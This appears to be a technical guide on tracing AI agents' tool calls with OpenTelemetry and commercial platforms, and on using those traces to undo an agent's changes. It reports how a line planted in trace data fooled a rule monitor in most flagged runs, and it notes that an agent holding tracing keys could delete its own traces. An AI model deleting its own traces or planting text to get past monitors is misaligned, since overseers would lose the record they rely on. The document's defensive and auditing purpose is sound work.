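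The other weakness is that the old value may be in a different trace from the write. If a user asks Claude Code to show a price list and, in the next prompt, to rewrite it, the read is in the first trace and the write is in the second. A policy that examines one trace at a time keeps the second and may drop the first, along with the old prices. Sampling by session would keep the two traces together, but the Collector's tail sampler groups spans by trace.

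### Sending action events separately

Teams can also record each action as a log event and send it separately from traces. The Collector's tail sampler processes only traces, so it does not drop log events. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can export traces, metrics and log events, so an operator can sample the traces and keep every log event.

*Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), a guide to OpenAI's coding agent, combines the two approaches. It recommends a 10% sampling rate for routine monitoring and suggests that companies with audit obligations export the agent's tool-decision events to immutable storage. Those events show which commands were approved, whether by a person or automatically. Reversing a command would also require knowing whether it ran and what it changed.

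Bindplane, which makes software for managing telemetry, describes a setup in which a Collector on each laptop removes sensitive fields from Claude Code's telemetry and forwards the rest to a central Collector, which sends each type of data to the system that needs it. Cost figures can go to a finance dashboard and detailed events to the security team. Part of Bindplane's reason is that a company that sends everything everywhere pays several platforms to store data that nobody will search there.

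Developers can also send unsampled traces to low-cost storage, and OpenTelemetry lists having this option among the conditions that favour sampling. Developers who build their own Collector can attach a function that runs whenever the tail sampler rejects a trace and could save that trace to an archive. With head sampling, they can set the library to pass dropped spans to a processor inside the agent's program without exporting them, and the processor can write the tool calls to a separate log.

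An event kept in this way may contain the identifier of a trace that the sampler dropped. The library creates an identifier for every span, even those it doesn't keep, so that logs can refer to it. An investigator who can't find the trace should check the sampling rules from that day before looking for a fault. The event also needs its own copy of the order number and the old address, because the spans that might have contained them are gone.

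## What a recorded result says about what happened

Even if the shop keeps every trace, captures all content and loses no spans, a trace shows only what the agent asked for and what the tool returned. The actual change in the order system can differ from both.

| | In the address update | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent asked for | Set the address on order 48213 to 14 Mill Lane | The tool's arguments |
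| What the tool returned | `{"status": "updated"}` | The result, the span's status and `error.type` |
| What changed | The address went from 9 Station Road to 14 Mill Lane | The order system |

These usually agree. The person undoing an agent's work has to find the cases where they don't.

### Span status and the result attribute

OpenTelemetry defines three values for a span's status. `Unset` is the default, `Error` means the operation contains an error, and `Ok` means a developer or operator has validated the operation as successful. Instrumentation libraries should generally not set `Ok`, so an ordinary successful address update ends as `Unset`, which means only that no code reported an error. An investigator who searches for `Ok` to list the changes that worked may find nothing.

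Developers could use `Ok` for updates that their software has checked, for example by rereading the order and comparing the address. They should set it only after the check, because `Ok` is meant to be final. It overrides an earlier `Error`, libraries should ignore later attempts to change it, and analysis tools should suppress errors on the span. If a developer sets `Ok` as soon as the order system replies and the comparison then fails, it is too late to mark the span as an error.

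OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors* counts an operation as failed if it throws an exception or returns an error in another form, such as an error code. The guidance includes a sample program that creates a resource unless it already exists. The program leaves the span's status unset whether it creates the resource or finds an existing one, but in the second case it adds a custom attribute with the value `already_exists`. If an agent uses such a tool to make a customer folder and the span lacks this attribute, someone who deletes the folder to undo the run may delete years of older files.

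`gen_ai.tool.call.result` covers only successful calls, so even with content capture on, a missing result can mean either that the tool returned nothing or that the call failed. The `error.type` attribute distinguishes these cases if the instrumentation detected the failure. A failed call may still have changed something. Instrumentation can put further details of the failure in the status description, which OpenTelemetry recommends keeping free of sensitive information, or in a custom attribute, as the sample program does. If an exception caused the failure, OpenTelemetry also recommends logging it separately, so an investigator should check the logs as well as the span.

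### A timeout after the change

The shop's agent calls `refund_order`. The payment service makes the refund after two seconds, but the network drops the service's reply, and the agent's software gives up after 30 seconds. The span lasts 30 seconds and has the status `Error`, the error type `timeout` and no result. The span would look the same if the request had never reached the payment service.

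The payment service's list of refunds would show whether the refund was made. A span from the service could also show that the request arrived, but a missing span proves little because the service may not send spans to the shop's platform.

The agent's next steps may also help show what happened. Composio's *Datadog MCP*, a catalogue page for tools that agents can use with Datadog, lists a tool for editing datasets. According to the tool's description, the agent should read the records before retrying if a network error leaves the result ambiguous. If the refund tool had a similar instruction, the trace would contain a read soon after the timeout. If that read shows the refund, the refund went through. If it doesn't, the payment service may still have been working on the request.

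A retry can also indicate whether the first attempt worked. Suppose an agent's request to delete a file times out and its second request returns "not found". The first request probably worked, although someone else could have deleted the file in between. If the instrumentation treats "not found" as an error, the trace shows two failed deletions even though the file is gone.

### A job that runs later

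Some tools only schedule work. For example, an agent calls `reprice_catalogue`, which returns `{"status": "accepted", "job": "rp-311"}` after 0.2 seconds. The span ends without an error, but no price has changed yet. If the job fails ten minutes later, the instrumentation can't add the failure to the tool span, because OpenTelemetry's libraries should ignore changes to a span that has ended.

OpenTelemetry has two span kinds for deferred work, `PRODUCER` for scheduling it and `CONSUMER` for carrying it out. However, the GenAI conventions recommend `INTERNAL` for every `execute_tool` span, so the tool span does not show that the work comes later. The system that runs the job may create a consumer span that links back to the span that scheduled the work, even if the two are in different traces. Without such a link, the investigator needs to take the job number from the tool's result and look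 it up in the job system's history.

The shop should check whether the job is still waiting before undoing anything. If it is, the shop can cancel it. If an employee instead restores the old prices at 10:05 and the job runs at 10:10, the job will overwrite them again.

### Partial success in a batch

An agent asks a tool to raise 50 prices by 10%. The price system changes 47 and refuses three. The tool span has only one status for all 50, and it depends on how the developer wrote the tool:

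- If the tool throws an exception when any item fails, the span has the status `Error` and no result. The 47 changes look like a call that failed.
- If the tool returns a list of outcomes, the status is `Unset`, and the three refusals appear only inside the result.

OpenTelemetry requires a separate producer span for each message in a batch if the messages are to be traced individually. The tool conventions have no equivalent rule, but a developer could create a child span for each price. Without those spans, the investigator needs the list of outcomes or the price system's history for all 50 products.

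Assuming that all 50 prices changed can create new errors. If the shop divides every price by 1.1 to undo a 10% increase, a product that never increased from $20.00 drops to $18.18.

### A retry that acts twice

If the model requests the same payment twice, the trace has two tool spans with different call identifiers. A retry inside the tool is harder to see. Suppose the tool sends a charge, waits 30 seconds without a reply, sends it again and receives a confirmation two seconds later. The payment service may have charged the customer both times. OpenTelemetry recommends not recording an error on the span if a retry let the operation complete, so the tool span shows one successful payment, with nothing unusual except its 32-second duration.

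Instrumentation for web requests can show both attempts because it creates a span for each request beneath the tool span. Two requests may still result in only one charge, since many payment services accept an idempotency key, an identifier the client sends with every attempt at the same payment so that the service charges only once. The service's list of charges shows how many were made.

The number of approvals can also differ from the number of actions. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe how software can carry out one approved action several times when an agent retries, delegates or resumes after a crash. Each attempt can use a new single-use token, so every token looks valid. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing the number of times the action has run with each approval, outside the prompt.

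### Failures that look like successes

A tool can return an error as ordinary text. The sample code in Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents for the Agent Timeline* saves a result whenever the tool function returns and records an error only when the function throws an exception. Suppose `update_address` catches a refusal from the order system and returns "Error: order 48213 has already shipped". The model can respond to this text with an apology to the customer, but the span created by the sample code would have a result and no error. Honeycomb's "Show Failures Only" filter depends on the error fields, so it would leave this call out.

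MCP has a flag, `isError`, with which a server can report a failed tool call in an otherwise normal reply. Datadog instructs developers to mark the tool span as an error when the server returns one, even if the call would not normally throw an exception. Some instrumentation has missed the flag:

- GitHub user strawgate reported that FastMCP, a framework for building MCP software, did not set `error.type` on any span. The MCP conventions call for the value `tool_error` when the flag is set.
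- jboolean (2025) submitted a fix for Datadog's instrumentation of the mcp-go library, which failed to mark spans as errors when the flag was part of the tool's response.

Older traces from such software may therefore contain failed calls that look successful. If the shop recorded the result, the refusal will usually appear in its text. Otherwise, someone has to check the order system.

The problem is worse when the tool itself returns a false result. A developer may have written `update_address` to return "updated" without checking the order system's reply. If the update fails, the span is identical to one for a successful update, and capturing the result only preserves the false report. Later steps may not correct it, because the agent is likely to accept the result. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark in which agents' ability to recover fell most when tools returned plausible but corrupted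 data without an error code.

To find out what happened, someone has to check the order in the order system, preferably without using the suspect tool. The order's change history is better evidence than its current address, because an employee may have corrected the address since.

### Old values in earlier reads

Even an accurate report of success normally omits the old value. Instrumentation usually wraps the tool function, so it can record the function's arguments and result. Neither has to include the old address, which is in the order system until the update replaces it. To record it, the instrumentation would have to look up the order before every update. This would slow the tool, require permission to read the order, and depend on knowing which lookup matches which update.

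A few tools return the old value anyway, such as a deletion tool that returns the deleted record. More often, the agent happened to read the record earlier in the run, as it did with `get_order`. The investigator can use the address from that read if:

- It is the right field of the right record. An order may have both a billing address and a delivery address.
- The agent did not change the address between the read and the update. A complete trace can show this.
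- Nobody else changed it in that time. The agent's trace can't show this, but the order system's history can. A change is unlikely if five seconds passed and more likely if the agent waited twenty minutes for the customer to confirm.

Some systems give each record a version number, which removes the doubt about other people's changes. The agent's software sends the version it read along with its update, and the system refuses the update if the record has changed since. If the update succeeded, the old value in the trace was still current when the update was made.

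An agent's own writes can also supply old values. If an agent changes an address three times, the arguments of each update contain the address that the next update replaces. To undo the whole run, the shop needs only the address from before the first update.

The captured message history may contain copies of a recorded result, so an old value can remain available even if the span that first recorded it is lost. The value can also appear in a later trace. If Claude Code reads a price list in one trace and rewrites it in the next, the model's input in the second trace may still include the old list.

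These copies can mislead someone who assumes they were current at the time of the model call. If the agent reads an address at 9:00 and the customer changes it at 9:20, the old address may still appear in the input of a call at 9:40. The copies may also disappear during long runs. Shah and Kathrotia describe compaction, in which the agent's software saves space by replacing older parts of the conversation with a summary or placeholder.

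### Missing fields in research trajectories

Shah and Kathrotia argue that agent traces omit key fields, partly on the basis of a study that replayed existing agent records through a rule monitor. In that study, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used trajectories, which are records of an agent's messages and tool calls, from three published benchmarks. They ran no agents themselves. They converted the trajectories into events and checked them against five rules. The rule for destructive actions was:

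```
□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))
```

It means that every destructive action needs prior approval. The other rules applied the same test to disabling protections, making payments, sending data out, and changing devices or settings.

The sample had 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in data can hijack an agent. It also had 483 attacks from STAC, which combines harmless-looking tool calls into a harmful sequence, and 571 records from R-Judge, which labels agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of records in which each field was available.

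| Field | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Identifier of the affected object | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| State before and after | None | None | None |
| Whether the action is reversible | None | None | None |

The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs. Because AgentDojo recorded no approvals, the rule for destructive actions flagged every deletion it recognised. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of risky keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

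AgentDojo lacks approvals because the user sends a single message in each run and the agent then works alone. For comparison, the researchers examined 1,980 trajectories from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that requires agents to ask before making changes. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the change. The permission was in the user's messages, not in a separate approval field.

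Every finished OpenTelemetry span has a start and end time, so the finding about timestamps does not apply to production traces. A company could check a rule such as "the customer must have consented within the past 24 hours" if its traces also recorded the consent. The standard tool span does have the other gaps.

Shah and Kathrotia compared OpenTelemetry-style spans with a more detailed record they had designed. Half of the 240 test runs contained deliberate faults. Checks based on the spans caught 23.3% of the faulty runs and wrongly flagged 35% of the fault-free runs. Checks based on the detailed record caught 98.3% and wrongly flagged none. The researchers chose faults that their record was designed to expose, such as lost instructions and reused approvals. They did not test timeouts or partly completed batches, so the 23.3% does not measure how often spans record the wrong outcome.

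Kekatos and colleagues also found that text in a trace can cause a program that reads it to produce a wrong result. One of their rules flagged payments to recipients who had not appeared in earlier account data. When they planted a line that looked like an account entry, 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs passed the check. None passed when the rule accepted only values returned by a lookup the agent had made. An investigator looking for an old address should likewise use the result of `get_order`, not a line in an email that looks like an order record.

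To fill the gaps, Kekatos and colleagues propose a record with twelve fields, including `approval_id`, `state_before` and `state_after`. They argue that recording all twelve adds little overhead because the software around the model has them when it calls a tool. It does have the time and the tool's name then, but it may need another lookup to get the old address, and the state afterward does not exist until the change has happened. If developers fill `state_after` from the tool's reply, a false "updated" will put a false state in the record, so they need to read the value back from the order system.

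## How commercial platforms format, keep and delete traces

Platforms usually convert a span to their own format before storing it. Someone who later undoes the agent's work searches the converted version, and can miss a change if the conversion dropped a field or guessed its value. The platform's settings also determine how long the span is kept and who can delete it.

### The same tool call in five formats

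Several vendors have their own vocabularies for agent traces. Arize AI maintains OpenInference, a set of attributes for OpenTelemetry spans, and uses it in its two trace viewers, Phoenix and Arize AX. LangChain, the company behind the agent framework of the same name, has a tracing platform called LangSmith. Datadog accepts agent spans in its own format, and OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, has built-in tracing.

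The table shows where each format puts the parts of the address update. The vendors' field names come from Arize's *OpenInference Span Kinds*, LangChain's *Run (span) data format*, Datadog's *HTTP API Reference* and the December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Tracing module*.

| | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference | LangSmith | Datadog | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of operation | `gen_ai.operation.name` is `execute_tool` | `openinference.span.kind` is `TOOL` | `run_type` is `tool` | `meta.kind` is `tool` | `type` is `function` |
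| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `tool.name` | `name` | `name` | `name` |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | `tool.parameters`, `input.value` | `inputs` | `meta.input` | `input` |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | `output.value` | `outputs` | `meta.output` | `output` |
| Error | `error.type`, span status | Span status | `error`, `status` | `meta.error`, `status` | `error`, on the span |
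| Session | `gen_ai.conversation.id`, on the agent span | `session.id` | No top-level field | `session_id` | `group_id`, on the trace |
| Parent | Parent span identifier | Parent span identifier | `parent_run_id` | `parent_id` | `parent_id` |

None of the five formats has a field for the resource the tool changed or the value it replaced, so converting a trace between them cannot supply either.

In LangSmith, `session_id` identifies a tracing project, which may contain every run of the shop's agent. An engineer who moves a search script from Datadog to LangSmith and still filters by `session_id` could get every conversation in the project instead of one customer's.

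LangSmith's `dotted_order` field, which is useful for reversal, lists the start time and identifier of every run (LangSmith's word for a span) from the root down to the current one. Sorting runs by this field and reading the list backwards gives a first draft of the order in which to undo them, although parallel calls still need checking. If the run directly above a tool call is missing, the field still shows where in the tree the call belonged, whereas an OpenTelemetry span has only its direct parent's identifier.

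LangSmith can also receive a run both when it starts and when it ends. According to LangChain's *Data retention*, both messages typically include the inputs. If the agent's process crashes halfway through deleting a folder, LangSmith may have a `pending` run that includes the folder's path. OpenTelemetry's built-in processors would have sent nothing about the deletion. A team that replaces LangSmith's library with OpenTelemetry could lose these unfinished records and not notice until the next crash.

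### What conversion loses or guesses

OpenTelemetry's transfer protocol specifies how programs send a span's identifiers, times and attributes, but it accepts attributes with any name. Two products can therefore both support the protocol but read the same fact from differently named attributes.

Axiom, a company that stores and searches logs and traces, bases its rules for AI spans on version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions, but its guide *Manual instrumentation* puts a tool's arguments in `gen_ai.tool.arguments` and, in its sample code, the result in `gen_ai.tool.message`. A search for OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` would find nothing in spans that follow this guide. Axiom also requires two attributes of its own, `gen_ai.capability.name` and `gen_ai.step.name`, so it may not recognise a span that meets all of OpenTelemetry's requirements.

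Claude Code's spans need similar work before Honeycomb can display them properly. They record the conversation, tool name and call identifier under the standard names, but the spans' own names begin with `claude_code.` and they lack the agent's name. Honeycomb's timeline groups spans by agent name and puts spans without one under "Unknown". The operator can add the missing values in the Collector, but if the operator gives two agents the same name, the timeline will mix their changes.

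Arize AX converts OpenTelemetry spans to OpenInference when they arrive, and Arize publishes the mapping. A tool's name, description, call identifier, arguments and result all transfer directly. Other parts of a trace fare worse:

- If `gen_ai.operation.name` is missing, Arize AX guesses the kind of span from its other attributes. A span with a tool name becomes a tool span. If the operation name is present but unfamiliar, the kind stays blank, and a filter for tool calls leaves the span out.
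- `invoke_agent` and `create_agent` both become `AGENT`, so a count of agent spans can include agents that never ran.
- OpenInference has room for one reason why the model stopped writing. If a response has several, Arize AX records none of them. One of the lost reasons could be `length`, a sign that the model ran out of space, perhaps partway through a tool request.
- If a span already has an OpenInference attribute, Arize AX uses it instead of the OpenTelemetry one. A filter that masked the order number only in `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` would leave it readable in `tool.parameters`.

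Arize AX keeps the original `gen_ai` attributes on the span, so an investigator can check each guess. Phoenix, by contrast, receives spans with `gen_ai` attributes but does not display them the same way as OpenInference spans, according to Arize's *OpenInference Semantic Conventions*.

Tool requests in model messages are harder to search after conversion to OpenInference attributes. Arize's *Tool and Function Calling* shows that OpenInference numbers each message and each request in the attribute name. If a message contains two requests to update an address, the second request's arguments are in `llm.output_messages.0.message.tool_calls.1.tool_call.function.arguments`. A search that covers only request 0 will miss them.

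Products also classify operations differently, and *GenAI Observability*, a comparison of the main schemas, calls this the schemas' biggest divergence. MLflow's *Attribute Mapping Reference* maps `chat` to the type `CHAT_MODEL` and `generate_content` to `LLM`, whereas Arize AX maps both to `LLM`. An investigator who filters for `LLM` in MLflow would miss every `chat` call and the tool requests in it.

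Conversion can also make an action's success look more certain than it was. Datadog's format has only two statuses, `ok` and `error`, and defaults to `ok`. A converter that turned Datadog's `ok` into OpenTelemetry's `Ok` would mark every unchecked address update as validated.

When an OpenTelemetry span has several exception events, LangChain's LangSmith uses only the first for its error field. If a refund tool records a timeout, then tries again and records "order already refunded", the field would show the timeout, although the second message is the evidence that the money left the account.

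The December 2025 code of OpenAI's Agents SDK converts a tool's result to a string on export, but exports nothing if Python treats the result as false, as it does with zero, `False` and an empty list. If a deletion tool returns a list of the files it failed to delete, an empty list means complete success, but the exported span looks as if the tool returned nothing. A result such as `{"status": "updated"}` is exported with Python's single quotes, which a JSON parser will reject. For a model response, the SDK exports only the response's identifier, so a platform that receives this form needs another source for the tool request.

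Platforms also choose what to show first. When a developer sends Datadog only a list of messages for a model call, Datadog infers a single input value from it. If any message has the role `user`, that value is the content of the last message, so it can omit an earlier `get_order` result that contained the old address. Datadog also stores links between spans in different traces but does not draw them in its execution graph. Someone looking only at the graph would not see that a scheduled price change ran later in another trace. Langfuse, an open-source tracing platform, warns that developers must copy session and user identifiers to every span if they want to filter by them. If the `update_address` span lacks them, a search for the customer's session can miss the write.

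Some translators keep the original fields, so their mistakes can be corrected later. Splunk's *Translate and collect data from AI applications instrumented with third-party libraries* describes one that merges several LangSmith input fields into `gen_ai.input.messages` and leaves the originals on the span. The same translator writes the provider's name to `gen_ai.system`, which OpenTelemetry has since replaced, so searches may need the old field name even for new spans.

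Before relying on any conversion, a team can test it with a few known calls, including a write, a failure and a call that returns an empty result, and compare what the platform stored with what the tool returned.

### Exporting traces

Customers can keep an unconverted copy of their traces by having the Collector send each span to both the platform and their own storage. A later export from the platform uses the platform's format and includes only the traces the platform still holds.

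Langfuse can export traces, scores and observations (its term for spans and similar records) to a customer's storage every hour, day or week. According to Langfuse's *Export via Blob Storage Integration*, Enterprise and self-hosted customers have this feature, Pro customers need an add-on, and the two cheapest plans do not include it.

Langfuse's retention setting can be as short as three days, and exports have to run often enough to copy traces before they are deleted. If a project keeps traces for three days and exports them once a week, Langfuse will have deleted about four days of each week's traces before the export runs.

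Langfuse's *Export to Blob Storage* describes a new default file layout that puts trace-level attributes directly on each observation. The older layout has separate traces and observations, so someone who searches an archive with both layouts needs a query for each.

Customers leaving LangSmith could also read their traces through the query interface. In the older version, LangChain allows ten requests per ten seconds, but only three if the requests give no start time. LangSmith's format has fields for the storage addresses of inputs and outputs. An export script should download the content at those addresses, because an address is useless after LangChain deletes the file.

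A new platform may not accept old traces. Datadog's interface for agent spans accepts only timestamps from the past 24 hours, so a team that moves to Datadog has to keep last year's traces searchable somewhere else. The limit could also exclude spans that a coding agent recorded on a laptop that was offline for a weekend.

### When a vendor closes or changes hands

Humanloop, a platform for building and monitoring AI applications, closed after the company joined Anthropic. In a notice dated 13 August 2025, Humanloop (2025) gave customers 26 days to export their data before 8 September, after which it would be permanently inaccessible. For example, a shop that discovered in October that its agent had entered wrong addresses in June could have consulted the traces only if someone had exported them before the deadline, when the shop did not yet know of the mistake.

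A sale can also leave a platform running with less development. The tracing platform Helicone went into maintenance mode after Mintlify bought it in March (Gottdank, 2026, *Helicone is joining Mintlify*). The service stays online "for the foreseeable future", with security updates and bug fixes. Langfuse, a competitor, advises Helicone's customers to export their data early, even if they plan to move only part of it. Langfuse has a commercial reason to say so, but the advice is sound because "the foreseeable future" has no fixed end date.

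ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January 2026. ClickHouse (2026) promised to keep the core features under the open-source MIT licence and to continue Langfuse Cloud as a standalone service. Langfuse's documentation still lists both the cloud service and self-hosting. Langfuse already ran on ClickHouse's database before the sale, so ClickHouse didn't need to move old traces to another system.

If Langfuse Cloud closed, the licence would let customers run their own copy of Langfuse, but it doesn't cover their traces, which they would need to have exported beforehand.

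### How long platforms keep traces

LangSmith has two retention tiers. In March 2026, LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* listed retention periods of 14 days for the base tier, the default for new traces, and 400 days for the extended tier. LangChain has since lowered the maximum to 180 days for cloud traces created on or after 14 September. Older traces kept their original retention period.

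Langfuse deletes traces automatically only if the customer sets a retention policy, but its cloud plans limit how far back customers can look (*Data Retention*). The limit is 30 days on the Hobby plan, 90 days on Core and three years on Pro and Enterprise. A Hobby customer can't open a trace from two months ago, even though Langfuse still has it.

Other platforms have similar limits on how long they keep traces. Braintrust's *Configure data retention* lists 14 days on the Starter plan and 30 on Pro. For ordinary application traces, Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* lists 15 or 30 days for searchable spans, depending on the plan. Datadog keeps any such trace that someone has viewed for as long as the account exists.

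If an accountant finds a January error in April, LangSmith's base tier will have deleted the trace long before, but the extended tier will probably still have it.

Shops that use LangSmith can set automation rules to keep the traces they are most likely to need. If any run in a trace matches a rule, the rule can move the whole trace to the extended tier. A rule that matches `update_address` therefore also keeps the `get_order` run with the old address. A rule for threads, LangSmith's term for conversations, moves every trace in the conversation to the extended tier, which helps when the agent read the address in one trace and changed it in another.

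This arrangement depends on the customer's budget. If the organisation has set a monthly limit on extended traces and reaches it on the 20th, LangSmith blocks rules that would extend more, so traces of writes from the rest of the month stay on the base tier and expire after 14 days. Reaching a limit on all traces is worse, because LangSmith then refuses new ones.

LangSmith deletes a trace after 14 days unless its retention is extended. Feedback sent through the API can extend it, but only if the request includes `extend_trace_retention=true`. Entering feedback on the website or adding the trace to a review queue does not extend retention, so a trace that an employee flags for a colleague could be gone two weeks later.

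Saving content from a trace in a dataset, a collection of test examples, preserves part of the trace. LangSmith keeps a dataset's inputs and outputs indefinitely. In Langfuse, a dataset item keeps the selected input, expected output and metadata after the trace expires. The item's link to the trace stops working, so the investigator can no longer see the other steps or their times.

### Who can delete or alter a trace

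The table compares the two platforms with Amazon S3's Object Lock. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends Object Lock for agent logs needed for compliance. In its Compliance mode, nobody can overwrite or delete a locked file until the file's retention period ends.

| Service | Default retention | What users can alter or delete | Tamper-evident storage in the retention and deletion guides |
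|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith cloud | 14 days | They can update runs and delete traces by identifier or metadata | None described |
| Langfuse Cloud | No automatic deletion, but limited viewing | They can delete single traces, batches or all traces that match a filter | None described |
| Self-hosted Langfuse | Indefinite | The same, and the operator controls the database | None described |
| Amazon S3 with Object Lock in Compliance mode | The owner sets it | Nothing until the period ends | Yes |

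LangSmith accepts updates to stored runs so that its library can add the result when a run ends. A stored run is therefore not a write-once record.

LangSmith users can easily delete too much when they delete traces by metadata, because LangSmith removes every trace that matches any of the key-value pairs in the request. If an engineer tries to remove one customer's test traces by entering that customer's identifier and `environment: staging`, LangSmith will delete all of that customer's traces, including those from real orders, and everyone else's test traces as well, and LangChain cannot restore them.

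Deletion may leave little sign in the trace store. Langfuse's *Data Deletion* says that deleted traces usually disappear within 15 minutes, with no confirmation, and that customers should query the data again to check that they are gone. An investigator who finds no trace for a certain afternoon has to consider deletion as well as sampling, an outage or a missing instrumentation hook.

Agents may be able to delete their own traces. Langfuse's sample deletion script signs in with the project's public and secret keys, which Langfuse's tracing library also uses to send traces. A coding agent that can run commands and has those keys in its environment variables can use them to delete its traces. The operator can prevent this by having the agent send its spans to a Collector on another machine and keeping the keys there.

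### A platform's audit log of its own users

Langfuse also has audit logs, which its retention policy does not delete. They record what people do in Langfuse, such as changing a project's settings, not what the shop's agent did to an order. A buyer who sees "audit logs" on a feature list could easily mistake them for a protected record of the agent's actions.

A platform's audit log can help explain gaps in its traces. If someone shortens a project's trace retention from 90 days to seven, the log may show who made the change and when, which explains why older traces are missing, but it cannot show what those traces contained.

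### What audit rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A shop's address agent would not normally count as high-risk. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

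Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A company should confirm the current date before planning around it.

LangSmith's new maximum of 180 days is slightly shorter than the six-month minimum, which is 181 to 184 days. A company that uses LangSmith cloud traces as its logs for a high-risk system would have to export them to keep them long enough.

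The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. Its audit controls call for each record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and which people, programs and objects were involved. They also cover protecting the records from unauthorised changes, keeping them for a period the organisation sets, and responding when logging fails. One optional control has the system shut down or limit its work if it cannot log, whereas OpenTelemetry's rule is that a telemetry fault should not stop the application.

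AWS recommends keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. By these guidelines, LangSmith's base tier is suitable for debugging, but even its extended tier deletes traces too soon for compliance. AWS also suggests standard fields for each log entry, including the agent, session, type of operation, reason for the decision and outcome.

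Some of these requirements help someone undo a change, while others serve only to establish who was responsible:

| Requirement | Where it appears | Use in reversing a change |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what was involved | NIST, AWS | Mainly accountability, though it may show whom to ask |
| Why the agent acted | AWS | Accountability only |
| Which object the action affected | NIST | Identifies what to repair |
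| The outcome | NIST, AWS | Helps if someone has checked it against the changed system |
| Protection from alteration | NIST, AWS | Makes the recorded values trustworthy |
| A retention period | AI Act, NIST, AWS | Helps with mistakes that people find late |
| The value before the change | None of the three | Would allow someone to restore it |

A company could therefore meet all of these requirements with a log that identifies order 48213, the agent and the successful update, but not the old address.

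Adding old values to a locked log creates a privacy problem. LangChain points out that laws such as Europe's GDPR require companies to delete personal data they no longer need, but nobody can delete an address from a file under Object Lock before the retention period ends. AWS recommends removing personal data before storage, which would also remove the address the shop needs. If the locked log held reversible tokens instead of addresses, the shop could delete the address from the lookup table when the law requires and still have proof that the agent changed the order.

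## Reversing an agent's run from its trace: a worked example

The run below is an illustration with invented details. Two of the shop's customers are named Daniel Reed. One of them, customer C-181, writes that he has moved to 14 Mill Lane, asks the shop to delete the old proof of address on his record, and wants $40 back for a broken lamp. The shop's agent opens the record of the other Daniel Reed, C-118, and does everything there:

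1. It reads the record, which gives the address 9 Station Road and lists one attachment.
2. It changes the address to 14 Mill Lane.
3. It creates a ticket about the lamp.
4. It deletes the attachment.
5. It sends C-118 an email that confirms the new address.
6. It runs a script that rewrites the delivery labels for C-118's pending orders, each of which is a separate file.
7. It requests a $40 refund on C-118's latest order, and the request times out after 30 seconds.

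The next morning C-118 phones to ask why his address has changed, and the shop decides to undo the whole run.

### What the trace reveals about each step

The table assumes that every span reached the platform. The default trace has content capture off. The full-content trace includes every argument and result, untruncated.

| Step | Default trace | Added by a full-content trace | Inverse action | Can the shop carry it out? |
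|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the record | `get_customer` ran | The record of C-118, including 9 Station Road and the attachment's number, A-17 | None | Nothing to undo |
| 2. Change the address | `update_customer` ran | The customer number and the new address | Write back 9 Station Road | Yes, with full content, because step 1 captured the old address |
| 3. Create a ticket | `create_ticket` ran | The ticket's text and number, T-902 | Delete or close T-902 | Yes, with full content |
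| 4. Delete the attachment | `delete_attachment` ran | The number A-17 | Put the file back | Only with a copy from outside the trace |
| 5. Send the email | `send_email` ran | The recipient and the text | None | No, it can only send a correction |
| 6. Run the script | `run_command` ran | The command `python relabel.py C-118` and the output "6 labels updated" | Put the six old files back | Only with old copies, or by generating the labels again |
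| 7. Request the refund | `refund_order` failed with `timeout` | The order number and the amount | Cancel the refund or charge the customer $40 | Unknown until the shop checks with the payment service |

The shop cannot undo any of the steps using only the default trace, which does not even show which customer the agent dealt with. The trace is still useful as a checklist because it gives the time of each call and the names of six tools that may have changed something.

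With the full-content trace, the shop can undo the address change and the ticket, and write the correction. For the attachment, the labels and the refund, the shop needs something that this trace would not contain under any setting.

### Inverse actions by type

To remove something the agent created, the shop needs that item's identifier. `create_ticket` returned T-902, so anyone with access to the ticket system can find the ticket. If the tool had returned only "ok", someone would have to search for a ticket with the same text. Deletion is not always the best way to undo a creation, since closing T-902 with an explanation would keep any notes a colleague has added.

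To undo an overwrite, the shop needs the prior state, which it has here only because of the read in step 1.

Reversing a deletion requires a copy of the whole object. Step 1 returned the attachment's number but not the file. If the agent had opened the scan, the trace might contain the words the model read from it, but those can't replace the document. The customer system may have a recycle bin, which is the easiest source if it restores the file under its old number. A copy uploaded from a backup may get a new number, which would leave any links to A-17 broken.

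A sent message can only be followed by a correction. Shah and Kathrotia note that the same is true of forms submitted on live websites. In this run, a correction cannot undo all of the damage, because the email disclosed one customer's home address to another. The full-content trace at least records exactly what the shop disclosed and to whom.

The script overwrote six files in one tool call, so undoing it requires the six old versions. Its output gives the number of labels but not the file names. If the shop keeps the folder under version control, someone can find the six files by comparing the folder before and after the run.

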